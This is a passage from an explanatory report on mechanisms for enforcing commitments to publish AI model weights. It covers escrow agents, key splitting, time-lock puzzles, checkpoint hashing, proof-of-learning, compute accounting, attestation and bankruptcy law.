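| January to March | Deposits each new version that it offers to customers | Tests each one in the same way |
| 31 March: due date | Publishes | Publishes if the developer has not |

Meeker recommends that the licence say "hereby grants" rather than "shall grant", because a customer holding only a promise of a future licence might need a court to enforce it. In software escrow, the customer usually pays the agent, since a vendor close to bankruptcy may stop paying and the agent may then refuse to release anything. For weights, the funder or compute provider could pay the whole fee in advance.

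Monthly deposits cost little, since storing an 800-gigabyte checkpoint costs roughly $20 a month at ordinary cloud prices. If the developer fails during training, the public gets a half-trained model, which may not be worth much. The deposits are more useful for revealing early that the developer has changed its mind about publishing. If the contract requires a deposit on 1 October and none arrives, the compute provider can suspend the run until one does.

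After December the provider loses this power. If the developer then refuses to deposit the finished assistant, the escrow agent still has a nearly complete base model, and another company could do the post-training.

The agent should check that the final deposit includes the tokenizer, settings and code as well as the weights, and then run the model on rented machines. This shows that the deposit works, but it takes further checks to show that the model is the one the developer promised.

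The date should trigger publication. On 31 March the agent publishes the weights unless an independent tester confirms that they are already public or a finding of danger is in force under term 8 of the model clause. Nobody has to prove a breach, and the weights are published if no one intervenes.

The instructions to the agent need the same care. The closest existing arrangement is that of the KDE Free Qt Foundation, which may release the Qt toolkit if its owner stops publishing a free edition. People have disagreed about both the trigger and the remedy. The agreement refers to twelve months passing after "a version of Qt" came out without a matching free edition. Astals Cid (2022), in *Qt 5.15 LTS and KDE-Qt agreement*, read this as covering every release, including minor updates to an old version, but the KDE developer he was answering thought the company could keep those updates for paying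 customers. In an exchange reproduced in *Changes to Qt offering* (Terrier, 2020), the Qt developer Thiago Macieira argued that the foundation would receive the code under a permissive licence but could choose to pass it to a single company. An agent holding weights should therefore be required to publish every listed version to everyone. It should also have to upload the files to several sites in case one removes them.

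The developer may still object. The contract can limit its objections to the two exceptions to the trigger and give an arbitrator 14 days to rule. If there is no ruling by then, the agent publishes. A cautious agent will also want somebody to cover its legal costs, because otherwise one threatening letter could make it wait for a court, as agents usually do.

### Who could be the agent

The compute provider is the most convenient escrow agent because it already stores the weights file. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), which proposes a public trust to license training data, gives the provider a similar role. The trust would send the provider a hash of the weights it has verified, and the provider would check that the developer is deploying the same model. Neither this check nor escrow with the provider would work if the developer ran the model on its own hardware. A provider may also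 hesitate to publish against the wishes of a customer that could rent from it again. If the law penalises the provider when weights stay private, the provider may instead want to publish despite a safety finding.

A foundation can have publication as its purpose, like the one KDE helped set up for Qt. But a small foundation may be unable to guard a file worth $300 million to its owner or pay for a long lawsuit. Its members may also believe in openness so strongly that they distrust every finding that publication would be dangerous.

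A public body has better security and is hard to bankrupt. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes giving such a body the keys to AI models to restrict their use. With "model locking", chips encrypt the weights during training, and nobody can use the weights outside approved environments until the oversight body supplies a key. The same equipment could instead help guarantee publication if the body had to release the key on a set date. Officials would probably be reluctant to release it, though, because people would blame them for any harm that followed. A new government could also change their instructions.

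A very powerful depositor might also take back what it deposited. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) raises this problem for an escrow in which the United States would deposit money or other assets to support its promises to other countries about AI. A country with powerful AI might be able to steal the deposit, so the paper suggests that the holder could destroy it if it noticed the theft. That threat would not deter a developer that had deposited weights, because the developer has its own copy and gains only if everyone else's disappears.

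Commercial escrow agents have the most experience. Escode's *What is software escrow* now lists "AI escrow", which covers a model's weights and the settings used to train it, and Codekeeper's *What is AI escrow* adds version histories and training data. Both companies sell protection to business customers in case a supplier fails, so the customer receives the files privately. An agent can also be sold, and its new owner could have invested in an AI company that would prefer a model to stay closed. NCC Group bought Iron Mountain's escrow business, and NCC Group (2026) announced in May that it had sold Escode to investment funds managed by TDR Capital.

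No frontier developer appears to have put weights in escrow for public release. A developer that wants to publish can do so without an escrow agent, and one that doesn't has no reason to agree to escrow unless a funder or provider requires it.

### Splitting the key

The developer can reduce its dependence on any one agent by encrypting the weights and dividing the key among several holders. The encrypted file is as large as the original, but the key is only about 32 bytes. Anyone can store the file safely, and publishing the model means publishing the key.

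Adi Shamir described the standard way to divide a key in 1979. Suppose the key is the number 7 and any three of five holders should be able to recover it. The developer picks two more numbers at random, say 3 and 2, and forms the curve

f(x) = 7 + 3x + 2x²

Each holder gets one point on the curve. The five values, from f(1) to f(5), are 12, 21, 34, 51 and 72. Three points determine a curve of this kind, so any three holders can work out f(0), which is the key. The first three would calculate 3 × 12 − 3 × 21 + 34 = 7. Two holders cannot do this, because infinitely many such curves pass through any two points. Real systems use much larger numbers and keep only the remainders after division by a large prime, so that two holders together learn nothing about the key.

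In a three-of-five scheme, any three holders can publish early if they also have the encrypted file. Any three can also block publication by withholding their shares, since the other two cannot rebuild the key. The table compares this with other thresholds, assuming that each holder independently has a 5% chance of leaking its share before the due date and a 10% chance of losing or withholding it on that date.

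| Shares needed | Holders who can publish early | Holders who can block | Chance of early release | Chance that release fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with the whole key | 1 | 1 | 5% | 10% |
| 2 of 5 | 2 | 4 | 2.3% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 4 | 2 | 0.003% | 8.1% |

Requiring three of five agents to agree is much safer on both counts than relying on one. A funder that cares mostly about getting the weights might prefer two of five, and one that worries about dangerous models might prefer four.

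The calculation holds only if the holders act independently. Suppose the compute provider, a commercial agent, a foundation, a university and a public funder each have a share. The provider and the commercial agent may both withhold theirs in the hope of more business from the developer, which would then need only one more holder to do the same. The developer could also pay holders to refuse. In the most extreme case of the earlier example, keeping the model closed is worth 300, and the developer gains 250 after subtracting the damage to its reputation and the lost benefits of publishing. It could offer three holders 80 each and still gain 10. One defence is to make every holder post its share on a public page on the due date, so that everyone can see who refused.

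The developer should not have a share. It already has the weights and can publish them whenever it likes, so a share would only help it block publication, by reducing the number of allies it needs to do so from three to two.

### Time locks

In 1996, Rivest, Shamir and Wagner proposed the time-lock puzzle, which needs no agent to release the key. The developer encrypts the key so that recovering it requires a calculation that takes a predictable amount of time. Anyone who finishes the calculation can open the file.

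The developer multiplies two large secret primes, p and q, to get n, and publishes n together with a number of steps, t. The solver starts with 2 and squares it t times, keeping only the remainder after division by n at each step. Each squaring needs the result of the previous one, so using more computers doesn't speed up the sequence. The developer can get the answer almost at once because it knows p and q. It computes the remainder of 2^t after division by (p − 1)(q − 1), then raises 2 to that power, again keeping only the remainder after division by n. It then uses the answer to mask the key.

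Rivest set a public puzzle of this kind in 1999, with about 80 trillion squarings, and expected it to last 35 years. Bernard Fabrot, a self-taught Belgian programmer, solved it 15 years early, according to *Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle, and Time Capsule of Innovations* (2019), from MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL. Fabrot used an ordinary PC processor and, according to Rivest's slides for CSAIL, needed three years and three months. CSAIL's *Programmers solve MIT's 20-year-old cryptographic puzzle* reports that a second team, with a specially programmed chip, was on track to finish in two months. Rivest said that hardware and software had both improved more than he predicted.

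The second team was about twenty times faster than Fabrot, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants publication on a particular date. A puzzle that would take Fabrot's PC nine months would take the second team's chip two weeks. If the developer instead makes the puzzle hard enough to take that chip nine months, a PC will need about 15 years, and the release will depend on someone with the right equipment caring enough to run it.

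The developer could also lock up a random number instead of the real key, and nobody would find out until someone finished the calculation.

A time lock is unsuitable for a model that may prove dangerous. Suppose a developer publishes the encrypted weights and the puzzle on 31 December, and in February an evaluator finds that the model would help someone make a biological weapon. Nobody can recall the encrypted copies or stop others from solving the puzzle. The developer could have guarded against this by making the key depend on both the puzzle's answer and a share held by a safety board. But the board could then block publication forever by withholding its share, so everyone would again have to rely on a keyholder.

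### Proving that a developer has kept the weights

Some developers have promised to preserve weights without promising to publish them. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) commits the company to keeping the weights of every model it has publicly released, or deployed for significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. It names no outside custodian. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* describes the first model to go through the company's full retirement process, in January 2026.

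Outsiders can't see whether a lab has secretly deleted an old model. A 2026 proposal would let them check with a "proof of retrievability". The lab registers a fingerprint of the file when it archives the model. It then regularly answers random challenges about parts of the file, using short calculations that require the data but reveal nothing about its contents. If the lab had lost 1% of the file's blocks, a challenge covering 460 random blocks would detect the loss 99% of the time. By the proposal's estimate, storing a multi-terabyte model would cost around $10,000 over thirty years. A lab could still pass the challenges by registering and keeping a file full of zeros, so an auditor has to check the file at the start.

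This is safer than escrow because nobody makes another copy, but it achieves less because the developer alone still decides whether anyone else gets the weights. For a release commitment, the proof would mainly be useful between the end of training and the due date. It would show a funder that there was still something to publish, and if the developer missed a proof, the funder would have a reason to go to court before the due date. Anthropic's promise lasts only as long as the company, and a funder needs escrow most if the developer closes down.

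Another 2026 proposal comes closer to a release commitment. Whenever a lab deploys a model, it would publish the model's hash and put an identical copy in escrow, to be revealed on conditions fixed in advance. One suggested condition is that public models already exceed the escrowed model on every risk the lab tracks. The reveal is meant to let outsiders confirm that the lab's published safety tests used the model it claimed to be testing. By the time the condition is met, the weights may be too old to be of much other use. A lab could also postpone the reveal by adding a risk to its list on which its own model still exceeds public ones.

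### If the developer goes bankrupt

A new AI company may run out of money before the date it committed to publish its weights. The weights may then be the most valuable thing its creditors can sell. Publication would destroy most of that value, so the creditors will probably contest the escrow.

American bankruptcy law can prevent the release of escrowed weights or keys in several ways. A bankruptcy filing automatically halts attempts to take the company's property. If the deposit still belongs to the company, Raymond explains, the agent may be unable to release it and may have to return it. The law also generally invalidates terms that change a contract because one side has gone bankrupt. Lawyers still write such terms, which Contreras attributes partly to habit and partly to their possible validity abroad. A fixed release date, such as 31 March, avoids this second problem because it doesn't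 depend on the developer's solvency, but it doesn't avoid the automatic halt.

Section 365(n) of the Bankruptcy Code gives customers some protection. Congress passed it in 1988, three years after a court let a bankrupt company cancel a technology licence its customer relied on. The section lets a licensee keep the rights it had immediately before the bankruptcy filing, including rights under a supplementary escrow agreement, as long as it keeps paying any royalties. VITA's *Bankruptcy of supplier*, guidance from Virginia's state technology agency, therefore advises customers to state in the escrow agreement that it is "supplementary to" the licence.

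The bankruptcy provision protects licensees, and the public isn't one. A foundation would have to become the licensee, with the right to publish the weights, when the parties sign the agreement. According to the Senate report on the law, the licensed item must also physically exist on the day of the filing. If the developer files for bankruptcy in October, during training, the foundation can at best claim the checkpoint that exists then, since nobody can make a bankrupt company finish the training run.

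It is uncertain whether a court would let the foundation publish. An escrow customer usually keeps the vendor's secret, so the creditors can still sell it. A right to publish the secret would leave them with almost nothing to sell, and they would argue that Congress never intended such a right. The parties could strengthen the foundation's case by making it the owner of the deposited copy and the disks that hold it, though creditors could challenge that too.

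### Theft and government orders

Each extra copy gives thieves another target. If the developer plans to publish in March, a thief who takes the weights in January costs it two or three months of exclusive sales. The harm is far greater if an evaluator has found the model dangerous, because the theft then defeats the safety exception. Encryption and a divided key protect the weights in storage, but the agent has to decrypt them at least once to test the model, since an encrypted model looks exactly like an encrypted file of random numbers. The agent could run the test inside the sealed-off hardware that cloud companies sell as confidential computing, so that its own staff never handle the readable weights.

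A government might also forbid publication. In 2026, American officials threatened to put foreign AI companies on the Entity List, and ComplexDiscovery told its readers to watch whether they followed through. An escrow agent will obey a lawful order, and no court would enforce a contract requiring it to disobey. The parties can only agree that an order suspends the duty to publish, so that the duty resumes if the order lapses.

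The five key holders could also be spread across several countries, with no more than two in any one. No single government could then block publication by giving orders to the holders on its territory, even if it was right that the model was dangerous. Sending the encrypted file to a foreign agent may raise questions under export law. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, a developer might have needed a licence to deposit controlled weights abroad before publishing them.

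## Checking the published model, and publishing during training

A release clause can forbid a developer from publishing one set of weights while keeping a better set for itself, but someone still has to detect a violation. Anyone can test how good the published weights are, but outsiders can't compare them with the alternatives, which only the developer has seen.

### Recording a hash at each checkpoint

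A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and changing a single weight in the file produces a completely different hash. During training, the developer can send the compute provider a hash of each checkpoint it saves. After publication, anyone can compute the hash of the downloaded file and look for it in the provider's list. A match shows that the file existed when the developer sent the hash, and the date it was sent shows whether the file is, for example, a checkpoint from October or the final one from December.

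Developers can agree to this easily because a hash reveals nothing about the weights. But a hash also gives nobody else access to them, so if the developer never publishes the weights, the funder has only a list of hashes of files it cannot get. The developer can also leave its best checkpoint off the list.

A hash doesn't show that the file contains a working model. A zero-knowledge proof, which convinces somebody that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it, can help with that. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes one in which a developer commits to a set of hidden weights and proves that they reach a stated score on a given set of texts. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), an auditor can choose the test inputs for such a proof, and the computation it requires doesn't depend on how long the training took. A funder could ask for one at the end of training and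 then expect the developer to publish the same weights on the due date.

Harmless changes also alter a hash. Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training before publishing it, so a hash from the August launch would not have matched the October file. Weakening the model would also have caused a mismatch. A contract that relies on hashes must therefore specify which changes the developer may make after the last hash and how it must document them.

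### Re-running parts of the training

A developer can show where its weights came from by keeping what *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) calls a "training transcript", which contains the training settings, the data and a series of checkpoints. Repeating the whole run would cost as much as the original. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed repeating only a sample of it:

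1. During training, the developer saves the weights at regular intervals. It also records the settings, which data it used in each interval, and hashes of that data.
2. The verifier checks that the first set of weights is random, as it should be if the developer started from scratch.
3. The verifier picks some of the intervals, loads the weights saved at the start of each, and repeats the training steps on the same data.
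4. An interval passes if the result is close enough to the next set of saved weights.

Repeating the same training rarely gives identical results, because computers round numbers as they add them and different chips add them in different orders. These small differences accumulate. When Jia and colleagues repeated a single step of training a small image-recognition model, they got almost exactly the same weights. When they repeated the entire run from the same starting point, the new model was about 96% as far from the original as an independently trained model would be. The intervals therefore have to be short.

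If the developer has faked a share s of the intervals and the verifier repeats k of them at random, the chance of picking at least one fake is

1 − (1 − s)^k

If a tenth of the training intervals are faked, checking 29 intervals at random gives a 95% chance of catching at least one fake. If a run of 10^26 operations has 1,000 equal intervals, rerunning 29 of them takes 2.9 × 10^24 operations, or about 3% of the run. The checkpoints also have to be stored. For a model with 400 billion parameters, 1,000 checkpoints take up about 800 terabytes, plus the extra data needed to resume training from them.

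Fake records are a serious weakness. In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) showed that a cheat could produce a passing record with less computation than honest training takes. They concluded that a provably robust check would require a better theory of how models learn. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still left this problem to future research.

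Later systems make faking harder by collecting evidence during training. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) has the trainer register one combined hash after each pass through the data. The verifier then draws random intervals to re-run, so the trainer can't know beforehand which ones to prepare. The trainer can delete the checkpoints that weren't drawn, which reduced storage by a factor of 5 to 17. But the largest models tested had only 500,000 parameters, and checking took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much work as retraining, mostly because the verifier also did a full training run for comparison. That would be too expensive for a leading model. However, most of the system's accuracy came from the random re-runs, which took little work.

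Developers can also remove the rounding differences. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) fixed the order of every calculation so that an Nvidia chip, an ordinary processor and a Mac all give identical results. They published a hash for each of about 81,000 training steps and a checkpoint for every hundredth step, so anyone can repeat a step at home and check the result against the published hash. Training this way cost about five times as much as with ordinary software. Partly for that reason, they used a tenth as much training data as a comparable model, OLMo 2 1B, and their model did worse on standard tests.

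Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, describe a system that gives a weaker guarantee with much less overhead. It keeps a signed chain of training records and re-checks 1% of the updates, which slowed the training of a 2-billion-parameter model by at most 19%. It works only if the trainer cannot tamper with the small program that signs the records. Even if the training data stays secret, outsiders can check that particular test questions were not in it. This would help a funder that pays a bonus for a high score, since a developer could otherwise earn the bonus by training on the test questions.

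None of these methods shows that the published model is the best one the developer has. A developer could train two models and hand over an honest record of the weaker one. It could also end the record early and continue training in private. Developers usually make updates smaller towards the end of a run, so a record that stops while the updates are still large is a warning sign.

### Counting the operations

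The provider's usage records allow a different kind of check. In an invented example, a developer rents 16,000 chips for 181 days. Each chip can perform at most 10^15 operations per second, and the provider assumes that it achieves 40% of that on average. The provider bills the developer for the total of 10^26 operations.

The developer then publishes a model with 500 billion parameters and says that it trained the model on 20 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, this accounts for

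6 × (5 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 6 × 10^25 operations

The remaining 4 × 10^25 could have several explanations.

| Possible explanation | Has the developer withheld a model? |
|---|---|
| The chips achieved 24% of their maximum speed, not 40% | No, and no operations are missing |
| Hardware failures forced the developer to repeat work | No |
| The developer ran experiments, tested the model or generated training data | Probably not |
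| The published weights are a checkpoint from 60% of the way through | Yes |
| The developer trained another model on the same machines | Yes |

The provider has good reason to ask about the gap, but it doesn't prove that a second model exists, because speeds vary a great deal even in honest runs. With ordinary software, Donaghy and colleagues measured speeds of 40.5% of the maximum on one machine with eight chips and 26.6% on six such machines with a slow network between them. Their own exactly repeatable software reached only about 5%. A developer that chose such software to make its run easy to audit would show a much larger gap than the one in the example.

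Finding no gap also proves little. The developer could claim to have used more training data than it did, which only a check of the training record would reveal. It could also use another 2 × 10^24 operations to improve the model after the published checkpoint. That is 2% of the billed compute, well within the provider's margin of error.

Better measurements would narrow that margin. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests comparing a data centre's declared work with readings from power meters or from devices that intercept the traffic between chips. It lists predicting how fast a given job should run as an unsolved problem. Its proposals are meant for treaties between rival states, so a provider checking a customer's work on the provider's own machines has an easier task.

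*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes chips that occasionally save a signed hash of their share of the weights. A hash that matched no point in the developer's record would show that the chips had been training something else. This would be much stronger evidence than a gap in the totals, but the paper estimates that the method is one to five years away. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) also estimates that countries could verify compliance with rules on AI work in data centres within a few years, if they made a serious effort to install special hardware and build a data centre that all sides trust.

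### Comparing it with the model that customers use

The model clause given earlier requires the developer to publish every version it offers to customers. Once the weights are public, anyone can check whether the developer's API runs the same model. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* suggests sending the API secret prompts unlike anything in the training data, then comparing its next-word probabilities with those from the published weights. Different models tend to give different probabilities for such prompts.

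The match will not be exact, because differences in hardware and software cause small discrepancies even when a company runs the right model (*Hawkeye*, 2026). Some developers also add noise to their outputs to make copying harder. If an API does not return probabilities, the tester would have to compare many written answers, which is slower and less conclusive.

Attestation avoids the guesswork because the hardware signs a statement of which file and program it is running, and the customer compares this with a public record. Tinfoil, which hosts open-weight models, already works this way. In a forum comment, FrasiertheLion explains that Tinfoil lists the weights and the rest of the software in a public log, and that the customer's program checks the log against the machine's statement. A commenter on *What If We Enforced AI Model Safety At the Level Of GPUs?* who had used the service to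 talk to Kimi K3 passed on an expert's warning that Nvidia's version of the technology has had little testing and may well contain flaws.

This check is closer to practical than the checks on training. In a discussion of *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute*, one contributor recommends verifying the use of models first, and relying on audits of finished models until the methods for verifying training are ready. The Institute for Progress' *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware Based Verification* proposes hardware that could show that a developer has not changed a model since its evaluation. This would help when a safety evaluator has approved one particular file for release.

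But attestation covers only the machines the developer chooses to include. A developer could run the published model on attested machines for the public and a better one elsewhere for a few large customers.

### Work done on other machines

Even if the published base model passes every check, the developer can still copy it to other machines and post-train it further there. This can make a large difference. Z.ai more than doubled GLM's score on one hacking test through further post-training. The original provider would see none of this work, and its count of operations would still be correct.

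Distillation, or training one model on the answers of another, is even harder to trace. The developer could use the promised model to write millions of answers and then train a closed model on them in another data centre. To the first provider, this looks like ordinary use of a finished model. If the developer sells the closed model, outsiders can tell from its outputs that it differs from the published one, but probably not how the developer made it. If the developer uses it only internally, outsiders have no outputs to compare.

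The developer's own engineers are the people most likely to know about a hidden model. Baker and colleagues include whistleblower programmes and staff interviews among their proposals because these need no new technology. How well these measures work depends on how many people know about the hidden model and how loyal those people are to the developer. A release contract could at least forbid the developer from punishing an employee who reports a hidden model.

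### Publishing checkpoints as training proceeds

A developer could also publish its checkpoints during training, so it never has much to withhold. In the earlier example, a developer without a bond keeps its model closed if doing so is worth $300 million, because publishing the model and protecting its reputation are together worth only $50 million. If last month's checkpoint is already public, customers can use that instead, so keeping the finished model closed might be worth only $40 million, and the developer would publish it. As with monthly escrow deposits, the provider can pause the run if a checkpoint is late.

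The method works worst at the end of training, when the provider no longer has that power. The last part of pre-training often improves a model more than the same amount of training in the middle, and post-training improves it further.

Several projects publish far more than their final weights. Apertus is a family of models from ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes version 1.5, which comes in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The project has released the weights, intermediate checkpoints, training code and data-preparation tools, and all the training data can be downloaded. It also provides a copy of the model from each stage of post-training. Users have to accept an acceptable-use policy before they download the final models.

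Publishing checkpoints together with the finished model lets researchers retrace the training, but it doesn't give the public any weights sooner. Apertus reduced how much it could withhold in another way, by building version 1.5 on a model that was already public. The project trained version 1.0 on 15 trillion tokens and released it in September 2025. It then trained version 1.5 from there on about 4 trillion more tokens for the small model and 2 trillion for the large one. If it had kept version 1.5 closed, the public would still have had the result of most of the pre-training.

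The Allen Institute for AI follows a similar policy with its OLMo models. It released Olmo 3 in November 2025 with checkpoints, data and code from each stage of development. Marin, a project that began at Stanford, does more of its work in public. It posts its experiments and code on GitHub, where outsiders can comment, and shows the progress of training runs live. Its 32-billion-parameter model came out in 2025. Live charts make it harder for a developer to deny that a run has finished, but they don't give outsiders a model they can run. Nous Research went further in 2025 with Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model, by uploading new checkpoints to a public site during training.

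These projects are poor evidence of what a commercial developer would accept. Universities and non-profits, which have little to gain from secrecy, run most of them. Xu and colleagues also acknowledge that fully open models are still less capable than the best open-weight ones.

A company would lose more by publishing during training. If it published a checkpoint 90% of the way through a run of 10^26 operations, a competitor could finish the training with about 10^25 more and perhaps launch first. Publishing the data would show competitors how the company chose it and could invite copyright claims. For safety, an evaluator would also have to test each checkpoint before release. Delaying each release by 60 days would leave time for tests and protect some of the company's lead. But the public would always be two months behind, and the developer could still decide to withhold the last two months'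 work.

A developer can publish checkpoints on schedule and still withhold the data that the training software needs to resume a run smoothly, its post-training methods and examples, and the results of failed experiments.

### Training on many participants' machines

If many independent organisations train a model together, the developer may not be the only one with a copy. In the simplest arrangement, every participant holds the whole model, trains it on different data, and regularly combines its changes with everyone else's. Prime Intellect, an American company, trained the 10-billion-parameter INTELLECT-1 this way in 2024, with machines on three continents. Each participating site had the complete current weights, which could be used like any other base model checkpoint.

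In 2025 the company used outside machines for post-training too. For INTELLECT-2, which has 32 billion parameters, participants generated answers with the latest version of the model, so the company had to keep sending them new weights, the part of the work that a developer would most like to withhold.

A developer can keep such a model closed only if every participant withholds their copy. If 14 participants each have an independent 10% chance of publishing, the chance that at least one does is 77%. Their contracts may forbid publishing, so a release commitment should explicitly permit it after the due date. The drawback is that a safety exception would also depend on every participant, since any one of them could release the model even if an evaluator found it dangerous.

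Other designs give each participant only some of the model's layers. A few layers are useless alone, so a participant would need everyone holding the other layers to cooperate. Pluralis Research, an Australian company, is developing systems in which no participant can ever assemble the full weights, partly so that contributors can charge for use of the model. The term "decentralised training" therefore covers both systems that give every participant the full weights and systems that give them to no one.

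The first arrangement works less well for larger models. During training, a common set-up needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, which is 160 gigabytes for a model the size of INTELLECT-1 and 6.4 terabytes for one with 400 billion parameters. Only organisations with their own clusters could hold a full copy of the larger model, so fewer organisations would hold one, and the developer could more easily reach an agreement with all of them.

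### Chips that refuse unpublished weights

The most drastic proposal would take the decision to publish away from developers. In 2026 the blogger andrekramermsc proposed "Verified Open weights", in which advanced chips would compute a fingerprint of a model's weights and would run or train the model only if the weights were public. Continued training would also need approval from several parties, for example three. The scheme is meant to avoid both corporate secrecy and a central licensing authority.

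If the scheme worked, developers would have no reason to break a release commitment, because they couldn't use a model they had withheld. In the earlier inequality, C would be close to zero.

Publishing during training is harder because the weights change at every step, and each new version is unpublished when the chip creates it. The proposal allows developers to publish only the changes, but for a model with 400 billion parameters, these could amount to 800 gigabytes per step, or 80 petabytes over 100,000 steps. Computing the fingerprints also takes time. When Donaghy and colleagues hashed their much smaller model at every step, training slowed by about 22%. The chips would therefore have to allow some private training between publications, and the length of that interval would determine how much a developer could hide.

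The chips would also need a reliable way to recognise a model, since weights are just numbers and the same chips run weather forecasts and other scientific work. Somebody would have to run the public register. Developers could also go on using the millions of existing chips that lack this feature. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* reports that experts disagree widely about hardware checks that rival states could trust. Optimists expect production at scale within two years for tens of millions of dollars, while pessimists consider it impossible. One company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, so a design change would need the consent of relatively few firms. But it's unclear why a chip company would want to restrict what its customers can run.

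One reader objected that closed models are in some ways safer because their developers can watch for misuse, citing a spying campaign that Anthropic detected by looking at activity across many conversations. Another reader asked about the "huge risk" of public weights and why ordinary legislation wouldn't be better. Özcan and colleagues, who want openness to depend on demonstrated safety, would presumably reject a rule that forced developers to publish every model. Such a rule would also apply to a hospital that had adapted a model using patients' records, and publishing that model could expose some of those records, since models can sometimes reproduce parts of their training data.

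The same hardware could serve the opposite purpose. *What If We Enforced AI Model Safety At the Level Of GPUs?* proposes chips that refuse any model without a safety certificate, mainly to stop people from running dangerous versions of open-weight models. Whoever controlled the list of permitted models could switch from one rule to the other.

In reply to the critics, andrekramermsc admitted that the scheme would be "a huge undertaking" and suggested starting with a check that a running model is the published one. Attestation can already do this. A compute provider could also apply a limited version of the rule to its own cluster without new chips. Each month, it would resume a customer's training only after the previous month's checkpoint had appeared on a public site with the right hash.
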